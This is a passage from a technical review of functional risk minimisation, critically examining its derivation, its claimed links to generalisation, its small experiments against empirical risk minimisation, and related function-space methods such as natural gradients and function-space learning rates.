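$$\ln p(y_i\mid x_i)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\left[\ln p_a(y_i\mid x_i)\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(a\mid x_i,y_i)\,\|\,P(a\mid a^*)\right).$$

The first part is the ordinary log-probability of the text under the adapted model. The KL divergence penalises moving away from the shared adaptation $a^*$. Without this penalty, $q$ could produce a prompt that contains the answer. Suppose the shared model gives a token a probability of 0.01, a loss of 4.61. An adaptation that raises the probability to 0.2 lowers this loss by 3.00, to 1.61. The total loss therefore falls if the KL term is 1.5 but rises if it is 4. If no adaptation is allowed, the bound reduces to ordinary cross-entropy.

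When the adaptation is a prompt, the method closely resembles a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each example into a short code and then reconstructs it. The codes usually have a standard Gaussian prior. In FRM the prior $P(a\mid a^*)$ is proportional to $e^{-\delta}$, so a prompt is less probable the more it changes the model's behaviour over the whole input distribution. The normaliser also returns, now over adaptations, because the KL term contains $\ln Z$, and $Z$ depends on $a^*$ and the shared weights. Alet and colleagues don't explain how to estimate it, and they report no experiment on a language model.

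## Whether functional risk minimisation explains generalisation

Large networks often predict well even though empirical risk minimisation (ERM) doesn't choose between the many functions that fit their training data perfectly. Alet and colleagues suggest that functional risk minimisation (FRM) may do explicitly what over-parameterised ERM does implicitly, because FRM in effect searches for the simplest explanation of the data. Their argument is short enough to check by hand.

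### A copy of the network for every example

Give each training example its own copy of the network, with parameters $\theta_i$, and require that copy to fit its example exactly. Then choose the copies that are closest together:

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n}\ \sum_{i,j}\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|_M^2\qquad\text{with } f_{\theta_i}(x_i)=y_i\text{ for every }i.$$

Here $\|v\|_M^2=v^\top Mv$. If $M$ is the curvature matrix $H$, the squared distance between two nearby copies is roughly the average squared difference between their outputs. Alet and colleagues present this as equivalent to the small-perturbation version of FRM. They also replace the pairwise distances with distances to a shared centre $\theta$, the parameter setting that makes the predictions.

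That replacement is safe if $M$ is fixed. Let $\bar\theta$ be the mean of the copies and write $\theta_i-\theta_j$ as $(\theta_i-\bar\theta)-(\theta_j-\bar\theta)$. After squaring and adding up, the cross terms vanish because deviations from a mean sum to zero, which leaves

$$\sum_{i,j}\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|_M^2=2n\sum_{i}\|\theta_i-\bar\theta\|_M^2.$$

The mean is also the centre with the smallest total squared distance to the copies, so the same copies solve both problems. For a constant model with the labels 2, 3 and 7, the copies have to be 2, 3 and 7. The squared distances add up to 84 over all ordered pairs and to 14 when measured from the mean of 4, which is smaller by a factor of $2n=6$. In a neural network, however, $M$ changes with the parameters, and the pairwise version doesn't specify where to compute it, so the two problems may have different solutions.

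For the five points from the previous section, the closest set of lines is:

| Point | Its own line | Average squared change from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2) | $1.185x+0.370$ | 0.066 |
| (−1, −1) | $1.296x+0.296$ | 0.008 |
| (0, 0) | $1.333x$ | 0.049 |
| (1, 1) | $1.148x-0.148$ | 0.206 |
| (2, 4) | $1.704x+0.593$ | 0.412 |

Each line passes through its own point, and the mean of the lines is $1.333x+0.222$, the FRM line. The last column adds up to 0.741. The total would be at least 0.853 if the ERM line were the centre.

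Each entry in that column is $r_i^2/s_i$, the squared error divided by the FRM variance, so the search for close copies reproduces the first term of the regression loss but omits the second, $\ln s_i$. The equivalence therefore holds in linear models, where $\ln s_i$ is constant, but not in neural networks.

### Simplicity and spikes

Alet and colleagues call the full set of copies a hyper-model. They describe ERM as finding the best fit within a class of simple functions, and FRM as finding the simplest hyper-model that fits all the data. They relate this to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

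But closeness is only part of what makes a hyper-model simple. A description of the five lines would give the central line and then how each of the others differs from it. The objective measures these differences but not the complexity of the central function, so that function can be wildly irregular without penalty. The compression bound that Wilson uses does include a term for the size of the fitted function's description, and that term makes the bound a statement about simplicity.

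The other comparison is with the conjecture that a trained network is a simple function plus narrow spikes that fit the noise. Alet and colleagues see FRM as an explicit search for the smallest change that each example needs. For large models, these changes look like spikes. In a network with 10,000 parameters, $s_i$ averages 10,000 if $H$ is invertible, so correcting an error of 1 typically takes an average squared change of about 0.0001. By contrast, each correction in the two-parameter example tilts or lifts the whole line.

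The resemblance is limited because the conjecture describes one function that contains all the spikes and fits every label, whereas each copy in the hyper-model contains only one correction. Adding all five corrections to the central line doesn't produce such a function. The deviations in the table sum to zero in both slope and intercept, so the result is still the central line, which misses all five points. Using each copy at its own training input and the centre everywhere else does give a simple function plus spikes. But this construction works with any centre, including a bad one, so it can't explain why some perfect fits predict well.

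Bartlett and colleagues call it "a wide-open problem" whether real networks have this structure. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) provide some newer evidence in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*. They trained fully connected networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. During training, the average activations for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class moved apart in the later layers, which suggests that the networks learned to treat the wrong labels separately. The two larger networks separated them to a similar degree, and all three ended up fitting both kinds of label about equally well, but only the largest network's test loss rose and then fell again. Separating the noise and fitting it perfectly were therefore not enough to make the test loss fall again.

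### Every perfect fit gets the same score

Suppose one parameter setting $\hat\theta$ fits the whole training set, and let every copy equal $\hat\theta$. Each copy then fits its own example, and all the distances are zero, the lowest possible value. This holds for every network that interpolates the data, so the hyper-model objective has the same value for all of them. Alet and colleagues don't discuss this case, although it is the one that made generalisation in large networks puzzling.

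The cubic

$$1.5x^2-3.5x+4+c(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

passes through $(1,2)$, $(2,3)$ and $(3,7)$ for any value of $c$. At $x=4$ it predicts 14 if $c=0$ and 614 if $c=100$, and the hyper-model objective is zero for both. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting from a tempered kind, where fitting the noise clearly hurts, and a catastrophic kind, where the function fits the training data and is wrong everywhere else. All of these would get the same score.

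Real networks can differ a great deal in this way. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 from two kinds of starting point. One was random. They produced the other by first training the network on randomly labelled copies of the training images with some pixels blanked out. When they then trained on the true labels without weight decay, momentum or data augmentation, both networks reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 84.8% from the random start and 56.0% from the other. With augmentation and weight decay, the figures were 94.7% and 94.2%, so adding an explicit preference to the objective nearly removed the difference.

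The actual FRM loss for classification might differ between the two networks, because it depends on the distance to the decision boundary. The simplicity argument requires only that each copy fit its example, so it would not distinguish the networks.

The regression loss isn't completely indifferent either. When all the errors are zero, the sum of $\ln s_i$ remains, and in a neural network it can vary from one perfect fit to another. Suppose we add a small constant $\alpha$ to every eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $H$, a common adjustment called damping. The average of $s_i$ over the inputs that define $H$ is then

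$$\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\alpha}.$$

This is the effective dimensionality of $H$, which is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that noticeably change the function. Wilson shows that effective dimensionality closely tracks the second descent in test error for a residual network and a linear model with random features. If two perfect fits have effective dimensionalities of 100 and 10,000, and $s_i$ is the same for every example, their log terms are 4.6 and 9.2 per example, so FRM would favour the first.

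The log term, which the simplicity argument omits, may therefore be the best reason to expect FRM to choose well between perfect fits. Alet and colleagues don't make this argument, and it has two weaknesses. The average logarithm can also be low because $s_i$ is very uneven across examples. And the log term never changes in linear models, although double descent occurs there too.

### When the two losses are the same

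The inputs used to compute $H$ matter as well. The previous section noted that FRM can reduce to ERM if $H$ comes only from the training inputs. To see exactly when, take numerical labels and squared error, and stack the $n$ Jacobians as the rows of a matrix $G$. Then $H=G^\top G/n$, and with a pseudo-inverse, written $^+$,

$$s_i=J_i^\top H^+J_i=n\left[G(G^\top G)^+G^\top\right]_{ii}.$$

The matrix in brackets projects vectors of $n$ outputs onto the changes that the network can make to those outputs. If the Jacobians are linearly independent, the network can make any change at all, so the projection leaves every vector as it is. The matrix is then the identity, $s_i=n$ for every example, and the FRM loss becomes

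$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(y_i-f_\theta(x_i)\right)^2+n\ln n.$$

This is the empirical risk plus a constant. As long as the Jacobians stay independent, gradient descent takes the same steps on both losses. The log term is the same for all perfect fits in this case, so it can't be used to rank them.

Including extra inputs when computing $H$ breaks the equality. For example, if a model has two training examples with Jacobians $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both have $s_i=2$. Adding an unlabelled input whose Jacobian is also $(1,0)$ changes the values to $s_1=1.5$ and $s_2=3$. The first example then gets twice the weight of the second, because correcting an error there would also change the output at the unlabelled input. This is a sensible use of function-space distance, and it requires information about inputs beyond the training set.

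Damping also breaks the equality. With Jacobians $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$ and no damping, both examples again have $s_i=2$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the values are 1 and 1.6, so the second example counts for less because its output is more sensitive to the parameters. With heavy damping, $s_i$ is close to $\|J_i\|^2/\alpha$, and the loss measures distances between parameters instead of distances between functions. An experiment that used only training inputs and some damping could therefore find a difference between FRM and ERM that had little to do with comparing functions.

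Even useful weights may not affect the final fit, because in a linear model, gradient descent starting from zero reaches the same perfect fit with or without them.

A similar result holds for optimisers that use curvature. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression with more parameters than examples, trained by gradient steps multiplied by an inverse curvature matrix. If the curvature comes from the training inputs alone, training from zero ends at the same function as ordinary gradient descent, with or without damping. Curvature from the whole input distribution, which can be estimated from unlabelled data, instead leads to the function with the smallest average squared output over that distribution among those that fit the training data exactly. The paper proves that this choice minimises the error caused by label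 noise within a broad class of such optimisers. In large problems, that error approaches the noise variance $\sigma^2$ with twice as many parameters as examples, and $0.1\sigma^2$ with eleven times as many. Ordinary gradient descent can do better when the labels have no noise.

Here a function-space measure does select one perfect fit over another, because it measures the fitted function itself, whereas the hyper-model objective measures only the differences between copies.

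### Small networks that behave like large ones

Neither derivation applies to a network that is too small to fit all its training data. Some errors remain, the Jacobians can't all be independent, and FRM generally differs from ERM. Alet and colleagues make their strongest claim about this case, which is that under-parameterised FRM behaves much like over-parameterised ERM. This is plausible to a degree, because a large network can fit an odd label with a local change, while a small network trained by ERM has to distort its one function to reduce the error. FRM assumes that a separate copy of the function fits the label, and penalises the central function only according to how large that change would have to be.

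They describe this as giving the model $n$ times more parameters, which would be about 82 billion for a network with 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 training images. But most of these are not free parameters, because once the centre is fixed, each copy is determined by the centre and one label. The network that makes the predictions still has 1,649,402 parameters. FRM can't make a small network represent a function that the network otherwise couldn't, so any resemblance to a larger network has to come from how FRM treats noise.

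In linear models, even that resemblance is limited. If the true average label is a linear function of the features and the noise has equal variance everywhere, ordinary least squares has the lowest variance of any linear unbiased method. FRM is also linear and unbiased, so it can't have lower variance. At the double-descent peak, only one function fits the data and both methods return it, so FRM doesn't remove the peak in these models, whereas extra features can. If FRM does make small networks behave like large ones, it must be because of noise whose variance differs between examples or because real networks are nonlinear.

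### What would test the compute saving

Alet and colleagues hope that FRM will save orders of magnitude of compute. As evidence that ERM is wasteful, they cite Frankle and Carbin's 2018 work on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which found small networks inside large ones that matched the full network's accuracy when trained alone from their original starting values. But the small networks reached that accuracy with an ordinary output loss, so the finding mainly shows that good small networks exist and are hard to find. Bartlett and colleagues similarly write that the real motivation for over-parameterisation is computational, because gradient methods find good fits more easily in large networks. The hyper-model argument does not show that FRM makes a small network easier to optimise.

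The saving also has to exceed the extra compute that FRM uses. If each FRM update takes ten times as much compute as an ERM update of the same network, a hundredfold saving requires matching a network a thousand times larger, assuming equal numbers of updates and compute proportional to size. In the earlier example of 5,120 curvature products per update, if each product takes about as much compute as one ERM update, the small network would have to match one roughly 5,000 times larger just to break even on training compute. The small network would still take less compute to run after training, which could matter more for a widely used model.

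A direct test would be to train one architecture at many sizes with both losses, on the same data with a known share of wrong labels, tune each method separately, and plot test error against total compute, including the solver's. If the claim is right, small FRM networks should reach the test error of much larger ERM networks with a tenth of the compute or less. The comparison should also include small ERM networks with weight decay and early stopping, and a loss that estimates each example's noise directly, since either might give the same gain for far less work.

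Lower error alone wouldn't confirm the explanation. On fresh inputs, the small FRM network's outputs should also be closer to the large ERM network's than the small ERM network's are. The researchers should repeat the FRM runs both with $H$ computed from the training inputs alone and with unlabelled inputs added. For regression networks large enough to have independent Jacobians, the version with training inputs alone and no damping should match ERM exactly, so any difference would come from the solver or the implementation.

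## Experiments that compare functional and empirical risk minimisation

The evidence for functional risk minimisation (FRM) comes from four small experiments by Alet and colleagues. They cover linear regression, value estimation in a simple control problem, compression of handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network. FRM beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in most of these comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. But some of the data contained exactly the kind of noise that FRM assumes, and the experiments compared FRM only with plain ERM.

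### Linear regression in one and ten dimensions

The linear-model test is the cleanest of the four because the approximations behind the FRM loss are exact for linear models. Alet and colleagues varied the source of the noise and compared the two methods' test errors. With one input dimension and Gaussian noise in the intercept, which suits ERM, ERM's test error was about 12% lower than FRM's. When the noise depended on the input, ERM's test error was up to 40% higher. With ten input dimensions, ERM's test error was more than four times FRM's, even though ERM had the lower training error, which is what it minimises.

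The one-dimensional results roughly match what theory predicts. In the earlier five-point example, ERM's excess error was 12% lower than FRM's when the noise was equal at every point and 43% higher when the noise was only in the slope.

The ten-dimensional result is harder to explain. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, only the slopes vary between examples, and there is plenty of training data. Under the FRM weights, ERM's excess error should then be about 2.05 times FRM's in one dimension but only 1.20 times in ten. The advantage shrinks because, if every slope varies equally, the noise variance at $x$ is proportional to $\|x\|^2$. The standard deviation of $\|x\|^2$ is 141% of its mean in one dimension and 45% in ten, so the examples become more equally noisy and the weights matter less. A fourfold advantage must depend on something else, perhaps a few very large inputs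 or a small training set. The result is therefore weak evidence that FRM generally gains more in higher dimensions.

### Value estimation for the mountain car

In mountain car, a standard problem in reinforcement learning, an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. The value of a state (the car's position and velocity) is the total future reward from that state, with later rewards counting for less. Alet and colleagues predicted this value with a weighted sum of 225 radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps centred on a 15 by 15 grid of states.

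The training data were steps taken by a near-optimal driver. Each step gives a state $s$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and the loss is the squared temporal-difference (TD) error,

$$\left(f_\theta(s)-r-\gamma f_\theta(s')\right)^2,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The label $r+\gamma f_\theta(s')$ therefore contains one of the model's own predictions, which is why Alet and colleagues call the TD error inherently functional.

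The experiment used batches of 256 and a learning rate tuned by grid search for each method. Error was measured against the true values of unseen states over 20 random seeds. FRM was competitive with ERM when the bumps were evenly spaced, and over 20% better when they were packed more densely near the centre. The denser layout gives finer resolution near a discontinuity that spirals out from the centre of the true value function, but it also makes the learning problem worse conditioned.

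Alet and colleagues suggest that TD errors contain complex noise, which harms ERM when the features are poorly suited to the problem. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The car's motion in the standard version of the problem isn't random, so much of the mismatch probably arises because smooth bumps can't reproduce a discontinuity. FRM has no general advantage when the model can't represent the true function, since its derivation doesn't guarantee a lower risk in that case.

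The training loss also measures something different from the test. If $\gamma=0.99$ and every predicted value is too high by 10, each TD error is only 0.1 (except at the end of an episode). Large errors in value can therefore produce small TD errors, so changing how much each step counts may have a large effect on the test result. Another reweighting of the steps might have produced the same gain, and a comparison with one would have been informative.

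### Codes for handwritten digits

The third experiment used variational autoencoders to compress images into short codes. Alet and colleagues trained them on plain MNIST digits and on three variants, with the digits coloured, shifted, or both. The ordinary autoencoder had a fully connected encoder, a convolutional decoder and noise in the pixels. The FRM version put the noise in the decoder's parameters instead. Alet and colleagues then trained a small classifier to identify each digit from its fixed code, and repeated this for several code lengths.

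The FRM codes gave better accuracy on all four data sets. The gains were small on plain MNIST and large on the variants.

The noise model predicts this pattern. A change of colour alters many pixels at once, so recording the colour in the code reduces a loss on pixels. If a small change to the decoder's filters can produce the same effect, the code can leave colour out and use the space for the digit's shape. I expect such a code to be worse for recovering the colour or position.

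Alet and colleagues could have tested the explanation directly by training a second classifier to predict the colour from the code, but they didn't.

### A convolutional network with eight labels

In the last experiment, Alet and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network that takes a CIFAR-10 image and outputs one number. They made the labels by drawing different parameter settings for this architecture, and gave each method only eight of them. ERM fitted its labels exactly and had a test error of about 0.125. FRM stopped at a training error of 0.052 and had a test error of 0.085, about a third lower than ERM's.

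These data are ideal for FRM because each label was generated from its own draw of the parameters, as a functional generative model assumes. The result still shows that the Gaussian approximation in the FRM loss, which looks doubtful for large networks, worked well enough to improve predictions in a small one. It is weak evidence about natural data, where nobody knows whether the noise resembles changes in a network's parameters.

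The comparison with ERM may also be uneven. Alet and colleagues wanted to know whether FRM responds to the choice of loss, which affects the approximate version only through the curvature matrix $H$. They therefore used two one-sided losses, one that counts errors only on positive labels and one that counts them only on negative labels:

| Training | Test error on positive labels | Test error on negative labels |
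|---|---|---|
| ERM, positive labels | 0.130 | 0.278 |
| ERM, negative labels | 0.323 | 0.119 |
| FRM, positive labels | 0.085 | 0.124 |
| FRM, negative labels | 0.136 | 0.084 |

FRM's error is lower when the training and test losses match, so it does respond to the training loss. But an ERM network learns nothing from the labels that its loss ignores, whereas every label contributes a squared error to the FRM regression loss, and the one-sided loss only changes the weights through $H$. FRM may therefore have learned from all eight labels while each ERM network learned from only some of them. The main results of 0.125 and 0.085 equal the averages of the matched entries in the table, so they seem to come from these runs. A fairer comparison would use an ERM network trained on all eight labels with ordinary squared error, preferably with weight decay or early stopping, which are easy ways to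 avoid fitting the noisy labels exactly.

FRM would have fitted the labels exactly, as ERM did, if it had used ordinary squared error, no damping and an $H$ computed from the eight training images alone. Since some training error remained, the experiment must have departed from at least one of these conditions. If $H$ was computed using unlabelled images as well, FRM used information that ERM did not.

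### Missing comparisons and replications

Nobody has published a test of FRM on a large network, and the version for language models remains untested. The experiments also don't give the two methods equal compute. In mountain car, for example, both used the same batch size, but an FRM update takes more computation, so ERM could have made more updates with the same amount of compute.

Alet i Puig reported in 2022 that FRM could improve on standard training. Alet and colleagues released their paper on 30 December 2024 and have not revised it since. No independent replication or follow-up seems to have appeared by December 2026. This doesn't count against the results, but they all come from one group's implementation.

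The most important missing comparison is with a network that learns how noisy each example is. In 1994, Nix and Weigend described this simple way to handle noise that varies with the input, as in the house-price example.

### Networks that learn their own noise level

A mean-variance network has two outputs for each input, a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. It learns both by minimising the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian distribution,

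$$\frac12\ln\sigma^2(x)+\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

Apart from a factor of two, the loss of a mean-variance network is the FRM regression loss with a learned variance in place of $s_i$, the variance that FRM calculates from the network's derivatives. Comparing the two would show whether calculating the variance works better than learning it from the data. Unlike a linear FRM model, a mean-variance network can learn a price variance that is highest for medium-sized houses.

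However, learning the variance causes other problems. The loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so its gradient with respect to the prediction is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$. Suppose two examples have errors of 1 and 0.1, and the network has correctly learned variances of 1 and 0.01. The gradients have magnitudes 1 and 10, so the example that the network already predicts well has ten times the influence of the other, whereas under squared error it would have a tenth.

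Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict both a mean and a variance for a sine curve with very little noise. The network began with roughly the best straight line and a variance large enough to cover the errors. Where it started to fit the curve, the variance fell, which gave those points more influence on training and the rest of the curve less. The relative weight of a badly fitted point dropped from about one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand. The fit was still poor after 10 million updates, whereas training with squared error reached the best fit in about 100,000.

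Their remedy, $\beta$-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the likelihood unchanged, and $\beta=1$ gives the prediction the same gradient as squared error. With $\beta=0.5$, which Seitzer and colleagues recommend, the two examples above have equal influence. These are some of their test errors (root mean squared error):

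| Task | Squared error | Likelihood | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 4.96 | 6.08 | 5.61 |
| Energy | 0.92 | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| Yacht | 0.78 | 1.22 | 2.35 |
| Sliding object | 0.0068 | 0.0192 | 0.0064 |
| Robot arm | 0.00103 | 0.00163 | 0.00096 |

The first three tasks belong to a standard set of twelve small regression problems, and training with squared error gave the lowest error, or tied for it, on all twelve. On the two object-motion tasks, $\beta$-NLL did slightly better than squared error. With the plain likelihood, the network for the sliding object predicted a high variance for some examples instead of fitting them, and these were the physical interactions that mattered most.

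Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) analysed a further problem with over-parameterised networks in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. If the network fits an example exactly, it can lower the loss without limit by shrinking its predicted variance towards zero. But even slight regularisation of the prediction can push the network to the opposite extreme, where it predicts a constant and treats all the variation as noise. They varied the penalties on the prediction and the variance, and found a sharp transition between these extremes when both penalties were weak. Useful fits required stronger regularisation, and their analysis reduced the search for good settings from two dimensions to one.

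FRM has some protection here, because the constraint on the average of $s_i$ stops its variances from all shrinking to zero or all growing to absorb the errors. This is an argument for calculating the variance instead of learning it, and Alet and colleagues could have tested that argument.

### Which fixes would make a fair rival

In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) proposed a fix that multiplies the prediction's gradient by the variance, which cancels the division by the variance, and stops the variance from influencing any layers it shares with the prediction. The prediction then receives exactly the same updates as under squared error, so learning the variance can make it neither worse nor better. The method is useful for estimating uncertainty, but in a comparison with FRM it would only reproduce ERM's predictions.

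Recent results are mixed on whether learning a variance can improve the predictions themselves. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that the ordinary likelihood beat squared error, but that a version designed to train more stably could lose accuracy when the data had no noise. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) describes joint training of the mean and variance as unstable, and its more stable alternative needed more gradient steps.

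In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on molecular, facial and tabular data, and mostly didn't see the optimisation failures that earlier work describes. The methods worked well when the researchers trained the networks until the predictions stopped improving and then rescaled the variances on held-out data. Without that rescaling, the variances were far too small. They suspect that earlier studies often stopped training when the validation likelihood was highest, which can be before the predictions stop improving.

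On their house-price task, California Housing, the ordinary likelihood gave a mean absolute error of 0.291, about 6% lower than the 0.308 of a model with constant variance. On one of the molecular energies it was about 4% worse, at 5.89 against 5.64. Across all the tasks the errors were similar, with $\beta$-NLL slightly ahead on most. Large predicted variances may be a more serious problem when some label values are rare. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026), which studies such data, still identifies them as a cause of slow learning and proposes training the mean and variance outputs separately.

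A fair test of FRM would therefore compare it with both the ordinary likelihood and $\beta$-NLL, and continue training until the predictions converge. If FRM did better than both on natural data, the variance it derives from the network would be helping. If FRM only matched them, the simpler explanation would be that it gives noisy examples less weight, as they do, which doesn't require comparing functions.

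## Distances between networks as functions, and penalties built on them

Functional risk minimisation (FRM) is one of several ways to use distances between functions in training, and researchers have tried the others on much larger networks. Most of these methods keep the ordinary output loss and either add a penalty on the distance from a reference function or use such a distance to set the size of each training step. None assumes that every example has its own function, so their gains don't test FRM's noise model, but they do show whether comparing functions is practical and what it is useful for.

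### Measuring the distance

The average squared difference between two networks' outputs is easy to estimate from a sample of inputs. If the outputs are probability distributions, one can average the KL divergence over $N$ inputs instead:

$$ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f(x_i)\,\|\,g(x_i)\right).$$

Two changes with similar squared differences can have very different KL divergences. Suppose a two-class network lowers the probability of a rare class from 0.01 to 0.0001. The squared difference is about the same as for a change from 0.50 to 0.51, but the KL divergence is about 180 times larger.

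Distances between parameters are a poor substitute for either measure. The hidden unit $v\max(0,wx)$ computes the same function with $v=1$ and $w=1$ as with $v=0.001$ and $w=1{,}000$, although the two parameter settings are about 999 apart. Adding 0.01 to $v$ raises the output at $x=1$ from 1 to 1.01 with the first setting and from 1 to 11 with the second.

Benjamin and colleagues compared parameter distance with function distance while training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. A parameter change of a given size generally altered the function more early in training than late, and the ratio between the two distances settled at about the time test error stopped falling. For most of training, larger parameter changes between successive passes through the data went with smaller function changes. A few hundred images were usually enough to estimate a function distance to within a few per cent,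 though distances between successive passes needed nearly 1,000.

All these distances depend on the inputs used to compute them. The functions $x$ and $|x|$ are identical over positive inputs, but over −1, −2 and −3 their average squared difference is about 18.7. Benjamin and colleagues average over images from the same source as the training data, so two networks at distance zero could still give different outputs for other kinds of images, such as X-rays.

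### Remembering an earlier task

A network that learns a new task often loses its ability to do an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The remedy that Benjamin and colleagues propose is to store some inputs from the old task, together with the network's outputs on them, and to train on

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|f_{\text{old}}-f_\theta\|,$$

with the distance measured over the stored inputs. They tested this on eight versions of MNIST, each with the pixels shuffled into a different fixed order. The network learned the versions one after another, and the memory held 1,024 examples in total.

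Without protection, the network had almost completely forgotten the first version by the end. The penalty preserved accuracy on that version better than retraining on the same stored examples did. It also beat elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, but it did not beat synaptic intelligence, which estimates the importance of each parameter differently. Those two methods store extra numbers for every parameter instead of examples. In a network of this size, elastic weight consolidation needs as much memory as 1,465 images.

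The comparison with retraining is the most informative, because both methods had the same stored images and differed mainly in whether they compared the network's outputs with labels or with its earlier outputs. It therefore supports comparing functions, at least on old inputs. The comparison with the two parameter penalties is less even, because Benjamin and colleagues tuned the strength of their own penalty but took the other methods' settings from earlier publications. They also measured accuracy on the first task, which wouldn't reveal whether a method had stayed accurate on that task by learning later ones less well.

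### The best step within a small KL distance

Ordinary gradient descent steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given distance moved in parameter space. Replacing that distance with KL divergence leads to the natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari developed in the 1990s.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss and $d$ a small step. The loss changes by about $g^\top d$. The average KL divergence between the network's outputs before and after the step is about $\tfrac12d^\top Fd$, where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, holds the second derivatives of that divergence. As in FRM's expansion of $\delta$, the first-order term is zero. The task is then to minimise $g^\top d$ while keeping $\tfrac12d^\top Fd$ at or below some small $\varepsilon$. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, setting the derivative of $g^\top d+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}d^\top Fd$ to zero gives

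$$d=-\frac1\lambda F^{-1}g,\qquad \lambda=\sqrt{\frac{g^\top F^{-1}g}{2\varepsilon}}.$$

For example, suppose a model predicts a single number $\mu$ with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The current prediction is 0 and the label is 1. If the parameter is $\mu$ itself, the gradient is −1, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the prediction to 0.1. If we write $\mu=10\phi$ and train $\phi$, the gradient is −10, and the same learning rate moves $\phi$ by 1 and the prediction to 10. The natural gradient divides this gradient by the Fisher information, $F=100$, so $\phi$ moves by 0.01 and the prediction by 0.1, as before. For small steps, the change in the function no longer depends on the choice of parameter.

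For Gaussian outputs with a fixed variance, $F$ is proportional to FRM's curvature matrix, but here it changes only the path that training takes, not the loss. When many functions fit the training data perfectly, the path can still determine which one training reaches, as Amari, Ba and colleagues showed for linear regression.

Benjamin and colleagues tried a version based on squared differences, which takes an ordinary step and then corrects it to reduce the change in the function. On CIFAR-10 it beat stochastic gradient descent early in training but not at the end. With its initial learning rate tripled, it reached marginally higher test accuracy than stochastic gradient descent. For a recurrent network processing shuffled MNIST digits one pixel at a time, it beat stochastic gradient descent but not Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Adding the correction to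 Adam also improved Adam's performance.

### Learning rates measured in outputs

$F^{-1}g$ takes a lot of computation for a large network. A use of function-space distance that takes less computation is to measure how much each layer's update changes the outputs and adjust only the size of that update. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Function-Space Learning Rates*, define a layer's function-space learning rate as the first-order approximation to the root mean square of those changes over $N$ inputs and $K$ outputs.

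Calculating every change separately would need $NK$ backward passes through the network. Milsom and colleagues instead combine the outputs $f_{nk}$ with random weights $\omega_{nk}$ from a standard Gaussian distribution:

$$\phi=\frac{1}{\sqrt{NK}}\sum_{n,k}\omega_{nk}f_{nk}.$$

One backward pass gives the change in $\phi$ for every layer's update, and the variance of that change over draws of $\omega$ equals the mean squared change in the outputs. For example, if an update changes two outputs by 3 and 4, the mean squared change is 12.5. The change in $\phi$ is $(3\omega_1+4\omega_2)/\sqrt2$, which also has variance 12.5. The method reduces the number of draws needed by assuming a simple pattern of correlations between the weights in a layer, which introduces some bias.

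Milsom and colleagues found that Adam's steps shrink in function space even when its learning rate is constant. In small transformers this happened in every layer except the input embedding, whose effect grew. The second matrix in each feedforward block changed the outputs about ten times as much as the final layer did, although that layer produces them directly.

They then used these measurements to transfer settings from small models to large ones. The best learning rate usually shifts as a network grows, and searching for it at full size takes a lot of compute. Their method, FLeRM, records each layer's function-space learning rate in a small model and rescales the large model's learning rates to match. If a layer's updates change the outputs by 0.02 in the small model and 0.08 in the large one, FLeRM cuts that layer's learning rate in the large model to a quarter. Across widths, FLeRM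 removed or greatly reduced the shift. It also helped when they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model with low-rank adapters, where the best learning rate without FLeRM rose more than tenfold as the rank went from 2 to 32.

In the depth experiments, one transformer variant became much more stable, while another had no shift to correct. Giving the layers equal function-space learning rates, instead of copying those of the small model, still let the best learning rate transfer across widths but produced slightly higher losses. The plots show training loss, and the models trained from scratch were small, so the results are evidence about tuning, not generalisation.

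### Gauss–Newton steps for language models

FLeRM changes only the length of each layer's step. The Gauss–Newton method also changes its direction, using part of the loss's second derivatives. If $z$ is the network's output, those derivatives split into

$$\nabla_\theta^2L=\underbrace{J^\top\left(\nabla_z^2L\right)J}_{\text{Gauss–Newton matrix}}+\sum_a\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_a}\nabla_\theta^2z_a,$$

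where the rows of $J$ hold the derivatives of each output. Gauss–Newton drops the second term, which comes from the curvature of the network itself. For squared error, and for cross-entropy on a classifier's scores, what remains is the Fisher matrix up to a constant, so the step is a natural-gradient step.

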